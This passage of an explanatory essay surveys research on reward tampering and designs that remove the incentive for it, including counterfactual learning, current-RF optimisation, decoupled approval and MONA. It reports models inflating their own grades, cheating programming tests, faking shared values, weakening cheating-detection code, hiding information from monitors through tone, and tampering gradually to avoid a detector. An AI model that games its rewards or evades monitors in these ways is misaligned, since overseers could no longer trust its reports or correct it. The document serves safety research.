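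In the experiment that accompanies Africa and Ting's proof about self-grading, the model didn't have to discover anything. They trained two models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to judge whether film reviews were positive, to do single-digit arithmetic and to summarise news articles in one sentence. Each training run lasted 500 rounds and cycled through 100 examples, under one of three conditions:

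- In the control condition, the model answered and an outside measure of accuracy supplied the reward.
- In the "honest" condition, the model also graded its own answer, but the reward still came from the outside measure.
- In the self-grade condition, the model's own grade was its reward.

The training algorithm compared each reward with a running average of recent ones. If the average was 0.6, training would make a grade of 0.9 and the answer that came with it more probable, and a grade of 0.4 less probable. The average rose with the grades, so only still higher grades counted as an improvement. The quality of the answer affected training only through the grade.

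On the summaries, Llama's reward in the self-grade condition rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed around 0.05, below the roughly 0.20 it had in the control condition. In the self-grade condition, the models' grades exceeded their accuracy by about 0.92 on the summaries and about 0.20 on the film reviews. Mistral still got about three quarters of its sums right while inflating its grades, so a model can learn to do a task and to inflate its grades at the same time.

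But the grades for summaries were also about 0.55 too high in the honest condition, where inflating them did not increase the model's reward. Only the remaining 0.37 or so is due to the model's control over its reward. Some of the 0.55 may come from the outside measure rather than overconfidence, because it counted the words a summary shared with a reference summary and would give a good summary in different words a low score. On the other two tasks, where right and wrong are clearer, models in the honest condition either barely inflated their grades or graded themselves too low.

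In the self-grade condition, the models changed the signal directly, because the signal was the grade they wrote. Africa and Ting call this wireheading, and it fits their definition, but it doesn't show that either model understood what the grade was for. They warn that a more capable model might inflate its grades even when these don't affect its reward, for example to influence whether a company deploys it, but their experiment couldn't test this.

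### Does gaming a test change the model in other ways?

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2025), a study from Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, examined what else a model learns when it learns to cheat. The researchers taught a pretrained language model about ways of cheating on programming tests, mostly through documents that described them. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on real programming tasks from Anthropic's own training, chosen because it was possible to cheat on them. One trick was to end the test program early with a code that means success, so that the tests appeared to have passed. This falsifies the report of the result without changing the tests, so it is closer to putting a photograph over the lens than to exploiting a loophole.

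The model learned to cheat, as expected. At about the same point in training, it also began to do badly on evaluations unrelated to programming tests. It cooperated with users who had harmful aims, and its reasoning sometimes described pretending to share its developers' values. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting this kind of cheating, it tried to weaken the code in 12% of cases. Its training had never rewarded it for tampering with a signal that people would use to judge other models.

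These results suggest that training does more than reinforce particular tricks. But they don't show that the model had come to pursue reward, since helping a user with harmful aims would have earned it none. In another version of the experiment, the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting. It cheated as before, but the wider bad behaviour disappeared. Two models can therefore cheat on the same test in the same way and still behave very differently elsewhere, so it is risky to infer a motive from the cheating alone.

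### What do models work out about their graders?

More recent work concerns language models that act as agents, with access to files and programs. In the *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), a model works in a closed-off computing environment and produces files for an automatic grader. It may come across a weakness in the grading, perhaps in the program that reads its files or in a script that measures performance. Its instructions don't mention evaluation or oversight, so it has to find any weakness itself. Depending on the weakness, an agent might exploit the grader as it stands or interfere with it, and a single exploit rate covering both would not distinguish them.

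*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in testing language models, lists examples of both. Some frontier models wrote programs to suit tests they could see or reused stored answers, and others manipulated the timer that measured how fast their code ran. On a benchmark for tool use, DeepSeek-V3 exploited flaws in 0.6% of cases, while R1-Zero, a related model with additional reinforcement learning, did so in 13.9%. This would be expected if reinforcement learning strengthens whatever raises the score, though *EvalSafetyGap* treats a comparison within one family of models as only suggestive. It recommends that researchers report whether a model could read the tests and whether the behaviour continues after they close the loophole. Checking whether it continues would also help identify the model's motive, because a model with one fixed trick should return to the task when the trick stops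 working, while a model pursuing the score should look for another.

A model has to know something about a grader to exploit it on purpose. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) measures that knowledge separately from the cheating. In part of the method, two other language models read a model's reasoning on a coding task and rate how specifically it predicts what the grader will accept, from 0 for no mention of the grader to 5 for a detailed prediction. In the paper's coding environment, open cheating appeared only once direct questioning also showed that the model had a measurable grasp of its grader. This pattern appeared in more than one model family.

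This is some evidence against the view that cheating is always a blind habit. But a model that has learned how a grader works doesn't necessarily aim for high scores. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* also found that training a model to follow instructions seems to improve its knowledge of how the grader works, while safety training can partly keep the model from using that knowledge to cheat. A model that never cheats may therefore still have learned how to do it.

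*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), by researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI, uses the term "reward-seeker" for a model that targets its grader's judgements instead of the behaviour its designers intended. Such a model can still produce correct outputs. In an older experiment that the paper cites, an agent rewarded for collecting a coin learned to run to the right instead, and the two behaviours looked the same as long as the coin was always at the right-hand end. The paper also reports that versions of several frontier models saved during training reasoned explicitly about what the grader would reward, without special prompting. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test of hacking skills. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), their main motive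 seemed to be to understand how the test's scorer worked rather than to steal the answers.

A model's reasoning about its grader is easier to observe than to interpret. Language models are trained on text about rewards and grading before reinforcement learning begins, so reinforcement learning can strengthen reasoning about reward that is already present. Turner's argument about habits didn't account for this. But the sentence "to get a higher score, I should do this" might only mean that the model should do the task well. The model might also be repeating a phrase from text about AI, or the score might be a means to some other goal. To find out whether the model is a reward optimizer in Turner's sense, researchers would have to offer it a choice between the score and the task.

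## Can an agent be designed with no reason to rig?

It is hard to tell from a model's behaviour whether it is pursuing the score or the task. Designers can partly avoid that question by setting up the reward so that the agent gains nothing by shaping its feedback. An agent that pursues reward then has no reason to rig, and training does not reinforce rigging.

### The reward in the envelope

Armstrong and colleagues explain their own remedy with an envelope that contains a reward function. Suppose people give a new agent one of these instructions:

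- Maximise the reward that somebody wrote in this envelope an hour ago.
- Maximise the reward that somebody will write in this envelope in an hour's time.
- Maximise the reward that somebody would have written in this envelope in an hour's time if we had not switched you on.

The first instruction gives the agent an uninfluenceable learning process, because the note already exists and the agent can only find out what is written on it. The second gives it a highly riggable process, since the agent can write the note itself. The third process is also uninfluenceable, because although the agent can still put its own note in the envelope, it learns nothing from doing so about what people would have written in its absence.

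This is counterfactual learning, in which an agent learns from the feedback it would have received had it followed a fixed default policy. In the third instruction, the default is to stay switched off. In general, the designer starts with any learning process, chooses a default policy $\bar\pi$, and fills in a table of reward functions for each environment $\mu$:

$$\eta(R \mid \mu) = \sum_{h} P(h \mid \bar\pi, \mu)\, P(R \mid h)$$

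To fill in a row, the designer imagines running the default policy in that environment. The original learning process assigns a conclusion to each complete history $h$ that the policy might produce. The row is the average of those conclusions, weighted by each history's probability.

This formula doesn't include the agent's real actions, so the agent can't change the table. The agent's real history matters only as evidence about which environment it is in, as the definition of an uninfluenceable process requires. The construction therefore works on any learning process, no matter how riggable.

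With silence as its default, the password bot now earns a point only for admitting users who would have known the password if it had sent no messages. Telling all hundred users "Fidelio" gains it nothing, because ninety of them wouldn't have known the password otherwise. If the bot also loses a point for each wrong admission, it has a reason to keep the password secret, because after telling everyone it couldn't tell which users already knew.

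### What the default costs

The mathematics doesn't determine which default to choose, and the choice can change the goal. In the grid experiments, the agent that followed the mother's answer was a counterfactual learner whose default was to walk to the mother. Suppose the default had been to toss a coin and ask whichever parent it picked. In the environment where the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the table would contain half of each reward function. If the parents' answers were independent, a child who heard "banker" from its mother would be only three quarters sure of the banker function, and would have to find out the father's opinion to settle the rest.

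Doing nothing is not necessarily a neutral default, because people respond to machines that do nothing. If a new robot failed to start, for example, its owner might write only a complaint to the manufacturer. Everitt and Hutter suggest a policy designed to influence the feedback as little as possible, so that the feedback indicates what a person would want without manipulation.

The agent also has to work out what would have happened, and nobody can check its answer against the facts. Everitt and Hutter think it can learn to estimate this if people's feedback arises in the same way in the real and imagined worlds, though the estimate may take a lot of computation. Predicting an unwritten note is probably easier an hour ahead than ten years ahead, by which time the agent's presence may have changed its owner's whole life. If the default involves asking somebody, the designer also has to define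 "asking" in terms the machine can apply.

The most serious drawback is that people may be unable to correct the agent later. The kitchen robot's owner, for example, had never thought about bleach. If the robot's default is to clean with water, she would never have raised the subject had the robot followed it. So when the robot uses bleach and she tells it to stop, her objection isn't part of the feedback it is meant to learn from, and it may carry on. The designer could avoid this by choosing a default that uses bleach, but would have to think of bleach in advance.

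Everitt and Hutter describe another kind of uninfluenceable learner, which treats whatever people tell it as evidence of what they want. This agent could learn from the objection to bleach. But without an accurate account of how people's remarks relate to their wishes, it may dismiss a sincere correction as uninformative. Either kind of learner may also seek more information than people wish to give. Everitt and Hutter mention an agent that forcefully interrogates its user, which would let it learn her goals without changing them. As Holtman's smiling teacher showed, an agent that can't influence its goal may still do terrible things to people in pursuit of it.

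### Judging plans by the present goal

People can keep the ability to change an agent's goal if the agent doesn't plan around the change. At each moment $k$, the agent predicts where its plans would lead and scores the results with the reward function it has now, $R_k$. It maximises

$$\sum_{t>k} R_k(s_t) \quad\text{instead of}\quad \sum_{t>k} R_t(s_t)$$

where $s_t$ is the state of the world at time $t$. Everitt and Hutter call this current-RF optimisation ("RF" stands for reward function). They trace it to Jürgen Schmidhuber, who needed it for programs that could rewrite any part of their own code.

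Armstrong's lever robot shows the difference the scoring makes. In this version, the levers that set the robot's goal are at opposite ends of the house, away from the two pizzas and the mud.

| How the robot scores a plan | What it does | Points |
|---|---|---|
| all rewards, by the goal it ends up with | cooks, walks to the cooking lever, pushes it and switches off | 0.8 |
| future rewards only, by the goal it ends up with | cooks, then abandons its plan to push the cooking lever | 0.6 or 0.25 |
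| all rewards, by its present estimate of the goal | cooks, washes and leaves the levers alone | 0.6 |
| each reward, by its estimate when the reward arrives | sets its goal to cooking, cooks, sets its goal to washing and washes | 1.05 |

The robot in the last row earns 1.5 points for the two jobs and loses 0.45 for nine turns. It scores highest because it changes its goal to suit whichever job it is about to do, so the points in this table don't show which robot a designer should want.

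The robot in the second row undermines its own plans. At the start, it intends to cook and then push the cooking lever. Once the pizzas are done, the reward for cooking is in the past and no longer counts, so it turns to the mud. If it washes first, it has no reason to push either lever, and it finishes undecided with 0.6 points. If it pushes the washing lever first, it ends up with a goal that gives the cooking no value, and it gets 0.25. A robot that foresaw this would begin by washing the mud just to stop its later self from choosing the washing lever. It would then push the cooking lever and cook, and get 0.65.

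The robot in the third row uses current-RF optimisation. It scores its plans by its current estimate, and pushing a lever would change only its later estimates, so it doesn't spend any turns on levers.

The robot's goal can still change by accident, as it does when the cooking lever is in the room with the pizzas. The change loses the robot 0.15 points by its original estimate, so a robot that foresaw the change would give up as much as 0.15 points to have the lever disconnected. Everitt and Hutter distinguish such an agent from one that plans as if its present goal will never change, and adopts a new goal without resistance when it does.

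The difference matters when the present goal is wrong. In their grid, the agent's reward function wrongly rewards rocks until the agent visits the user, who corrects it. An agent that foresees the correction avoids the user and gathers rocks, while one that ignores it when planning takes the direct route past the user, receives the correction and gathers diamonds.

In *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, Everitt, Kumar and Hutter report an experiment on a similar grid, where words on the floor determine which objects earn reward and the agent can push the words around. A standard agent soon learned to push the word and collect rocks, which were more plentiful than diamonds. They also trained an agent that separately predicted how many rocks and how many diamonds it would bring to the goal area. The words on the floor at each moment determined which prediction it maximised.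 This agent earned less reward than the standard agent but was much better at collecting diamonds.

Current-RF optimisation blocks tampering with the reward function, including tampering through people's feedback. This assumes that the function affects the world only through the agent's choices. Otherwise, the agent might change its function to impress people who can read it, for example to convince them that the agent will cooperate. The function must also score the state of the world, not its own future settings.

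An agent that ignores changes to its goal has no reason to cause them, even when it should. If the levers are replaced by an owner who has already decided, the robot won't use a turn to ask her, though an uninfluenceable learner would, because by the robot's current estimate her answer can't improve anything. Everitt and Hutter propose combining the two designs, so that the agent learns in an uninfluenceable way but ignores the possibility that people will replace the learning process itself. If that process starts to ignore sensible corrections, people can replace it without the agent resisting.

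None of this stops the kitchen robot from taping a photograph over its lens, because its present reward function also scores pictures. To block observation tampering, Everitt and Hutter add Hibbard's idea of scoring what the agent believes about the world. They conclude that the two principles can be combined and that, under their assumptions, an agent with both would have no reason for either kind of tampering.

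### Leaving out one route to the reward

Sometimes a person, rather than a reward function, needs protecting. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) calls part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to say what it ought to be like and easy to harm on purpose. A user's political opinions are an example. Few people would trust a company to write down which opinions its recommender should encourage, but the company might agree that the recommender shouldn't gain reward by changing users' opinions.

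A path-specific objective leaves out any reward that the agent gains by way of the delicate part. Let $Z$ be the delicate part, $a$ the action under consideration and $\bar a$ a default action. The agent scores $a$ by the reward it would earn if $Z$ developed as it would have done after $\bar a$:

$$U(a, Z_{\bar a})$$

Suppose a viewer clicks on 60% of documentaries and 30% of prank videos, but after being shown three prank videos she would click on 80% of them. Over ten videos, a recommender that shows only documentaries gets 6 clicks on average. One that shows only pranks gets 0.9 from the first three and 5.6 from the other seven, for a total of 6.5, so an ordinary recommender will show her pranks and change her tastes. A path-specific objective counts clicks as if her tastes had stayed where they started, so ten prank videos count for 3 clicks and the recommender shows documentaries.

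The agent may still respond to the delicate part when something else changes it. Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. A person is blocking the short path, beside a river. The long path earns 1 point, and the short path earns 10 once the person is out of the way. A standard agent pushes the person into the river. An agent whose objective holds the person's position fixed takes the long path, because by its reckoning the short one stays blocked. But if it makes a random move that knocks the person into the river, it then takes the short path. (Its objective gives it no reason to help the person out.)

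Designers can estimate how the delicate part would have developed by simulating a default policy, using a rule for how that part normally changes, or assuming it stays as it is. Farquhar and colleagues point out that several other designs are special cases of this approach. To protect the reward function, counterfactual learning simulates a default policy, and current-RF optimisation holds the function at its present value.

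They tested all three estimates in the news simulation that Krueger and colleagues had used, protecting users' interests but not their loyalty to the service. Over 100 runs, each estimate slowed the drift in users' interests without meaningfully reducing accuracy, and added less than 15% to the training time. Loyalty changed about as much as before, as intended.

Users' interests still drifted. Even random recommendations caused some drift, because drift is built into the simulation, and accurate recommendations increased it by showing users the same topics more often. A path-specific objective removes the agent's reason to change people, but it makes the agent safe only if the protected part can withstand side effects. Farquhar and colleagues call this stability and say it seems hard to prove. They also show that designers can't measure these effects over more than one step through experiments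 alone, so they need a simulation or further assumptions.

### Asking about an action the agent didn't take

A supervisor can also tell an agent which actions she approves of. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that learn from such approval and can tamper with it. In ordinary training, the agent receives feedback on the action it takes. If that action corrupts the feedback, the agent learns from the corrupted version and never finds out what the supervisor thought.

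With decoupled approval, the agent picks two actions independently from the same policy. It carries out one and asks the supervisor about the other. Training uses her answer only to raise or lower the probability of the action the agent asked about.

Suppose the kitchen robot can wipe the table or press a button that adds 10 points to the next approval score. Its owner gives wiping 1 point and pressing the button 0. In ordinary training, wiping earns 1 and the button earns 10, so the robot learns to press the button. Suppose instead that it uses decoupled approval and currently chooses each action half the time. Whichever action it asks about, it will have pressed the button half the time, adding an average of 5 points to the score. Wiping therefore averages 6 and the button 5, so training makes the robot more likely to wipe.

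Uesato and colleagues prove that this works whenever tampering adds the same amount to the approval of every action. They tested it in a simulated 3D world where the distance between two blocks represented the feedback, so an agent could change its feedback by moving the blocks. The agents had to collect small apples worth 1 point, then stand on a sensor that opened a door to a large apple worth 10. They counted an episode as tampering if the feedback was ever wrong by more than 10 points.

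| How the agent learned | Episodes with tampering | Average true score |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| the same, with a penalty when a detector spotted tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| approval of its own action, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| approval of its own action, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
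| true rewards, which it couldn't corrupt | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent in the last row had nothing to gain by moving the blocks, so its 6% was presumably accidental. The best version of decoupled approval matched that figure. The detector had caught nearly every case in tests on a separate agent, but the agent trained against it learned to move each block a little at a time and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

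The approval in these experiments came from a program that had learned the true rewards. A real supervisor couldn't match that, and she would also have to judge actions whose effects she hadn't seen. Uesato and colleagues think that their assumption about tampering is too strong for many real settings, because some actions increase approval specifically for themselves. For example, the robot might persuade its owner that covering the crumbs with a tablecloth counts as cleaning. She would then approve of covering them whenever the robot asked about it, whatever it was doing at the time. Decoupling protects much less against this kind of persuasion than against a button that raises every score.

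### Rewarding one step at a time

Decoupling can't explain all of the improvement in those experiments, because the agents that received approval of their own actions also tampered much less than the ordinary agent. Unlike the ordinary agent, they looked only one step ahead, since the approval already reflected an action's later consequences. They gathered apples until they came across a block, moved it to raise their feedback, and went back to the apples. An agent that looks only one step ahead has no reason to create opportunities to tamper, but it still has a reason to take the ones it comes across.

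Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, applied this idea to language models. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Ordinary training credits each action with the rewards of all later steps. MONA credits it only with

$$r^I + r^A$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be for the rest of the task. The agent can still learn to make preparations if the overseer understands why they help. It won't learn to prepare a trick whose benefits only show up later.

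In one experiment, a model based on Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. In the first step, it earned reward for correct tests, whether or not they covered the problem. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but overly simple tests, such as ones that all had the same answer, and then a trivial program that passed them. With MONA, it earned less measured reward but did better on a separate set of good tests. Both methods gave the same rewards at each step, and differed only in that ordinary training also used the reward for passing the tests to train how the model wrote them.

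In another experiment, the model rewrote a loan application to leave out the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the rewritten text alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model scored higher than was possible without using nationality, though a monitor found almost no mention of it. The model had learned to convey nationality through tone, describing a Welsh applicant's circumstances favourably and an English applicant's with more doubt when their finances were the same. When the researchers swapped the nationalities, its performance fell sharply. The MONA model scored about as well as possible without nationality, and the swap didn't affect its performance.

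The monitor may not have caused the model to hide what it was doing. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's reward, so that the model was rewarded for mentioning nationality, but it still used tone. They think the model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality before this training began.

A simpler experiment varied the horizon directly. An agent on a grid earned a point for each box it pushed into a hole, and a camera ended the episode when it saw a box go in. The agent could block the camera with one box and then push both into the hole. It did this with longer horizons but not with a horizon of one step. But when Farquhar and colleagues made the overseer's estimates less accurate, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well. A designer who shortens the horizon therefore relies more on the overseer's foresight.

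The overseer's approval also must not depend on what actually happens next. In a variant of the loan experiment, the researchers calculated approval by letting a frozen model finish the job and scoring the result. The trained model learned to convey nationality to the frozen one, and the cheating returned.

MONA does not prevent tampering that takes only one step. In the programming experiment, the model could still write a program that recognised each test and printed the expected answer. More generally, a MONA agent still has an incentive to make its overseer think well of the current action, which a single flattering message may achieve. Smaller steps help because people can judge them more easily. If one step is an instruction as broad as "deal with the customer's complaint", the agent can try many ways of persuading the customer within that step.

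A short horizon in the training objective doesn't guarantee short-sighted behaviour either. When Krueger and colleagues used population-based training, many of their learners came to improve their future circumstances anyway. A language model may also have aims from other parts of its training. Farquhar and colleagues accept that a model with an established character might pursue a trick over many steps even if MONA doesn't encourage this.

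MONA's drawback is that it also keeps the agent from learning good strategies if the overseer can't see why they are good. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move that experts first took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. An agent trained with MONA would probably never have learned it. In early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of the time and recommended trying better monitoring first. They developed MONA for systems whose plans people can no longer evaluate.

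### What each design gives up

| Design | What it blocks | What it relies on | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| counterfactual learning | steering the goal through feedback | a sensible default and good predictions of what would have followed from it | corrections that the default wouldn't have prompted |
| treating feedback as evidence | steering the goal through feedback | a correct account of how feedback relates to people's wishes | corrections that the agent wrongly judges uninformative |
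| current-RF optimisation, ignoring changes | tampering with the reward function or feedback | a reward function that affects the world only through the agent's choices | any reason to ask questions or protect the goal from accidents |
| scoring the agent's beliefs | observation tampering | a reward function that can interpret those beliefs | a reward function that is harder to build |
| path-specific objective | gaining reward through a protected part of the world | a model of the agent's effects, and a protected part that withstands side effects | reward that the agent could have earned through the protected part |
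| decoupled approval | tampering that raises approval of all actions equally | a supervisor who can judge actions the agent didn't take | more demanding feedback |
| MONA | tampering that takes several steps | an overseer who can judge how useful each step will be | good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand |

A designer can combine some of these, but will still have to trust somebody's judgement. In the first two rows, the designer has to make the important judgements before the agent starts. In the last two, people make them while the agent is learning, so a persuasive agent may still be able to influence those judgements.

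### Accepting a little rigging

Designers who want to keep the ability to correct the agent can use Armstrong's fallback, which is to accept a little rigging. To rely on it, they would have to measure how much the agent can shift what it learns.

The 2020 paper contains a possible starting point, although Armstrong and colleagues use it only to explain a theorem. For two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$, they subtract one expected reward function from the other:

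$$D(\pi, \pi') = \sum_h P(h \mid \pi)\, e(h) - \sum_h P(h \mid \pi')\, e(h)$$

Here $e(h)$ is the average of the candidate reward functions after the complete history $h$. If $D$ isn't zero, the agent can rig the process by choosing between the two policies.

$D$ is a difference between reward functions, so a designer would still have to turn it into a number. The designer could measure how much probability moves from one candidate reward function to another, but a small shift towards a disastrous goal may matter more than a large shift between two similar ones. Measuring the difference in reward instead would make the result depend on the units, just as the child's choice of parent depended on how many points a career in medicine was worth. The designer would also have to decide which policies to compare. The worst pair may include a policy the agent would never follow, and the policy it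 is likely to choose may change as it becomes more capable.

Even a good measure of size wouldn't distinguish welcome influence from unwelcome. When the kitchen robot uses bleach, its probability of learning a goal that forbids bleach rises from 0 to 0.8. The bot raises the average probability that admitting a user earns a point from 0.1 to 1 by broadcasting the password. A limit strict enough to stop the bot by a comfortable margin would also stop the owner's objection from counting. The chess player that swaps its reward functions before the coin toss, then loses on purpose, would pass any limit because its $D$ is zero.
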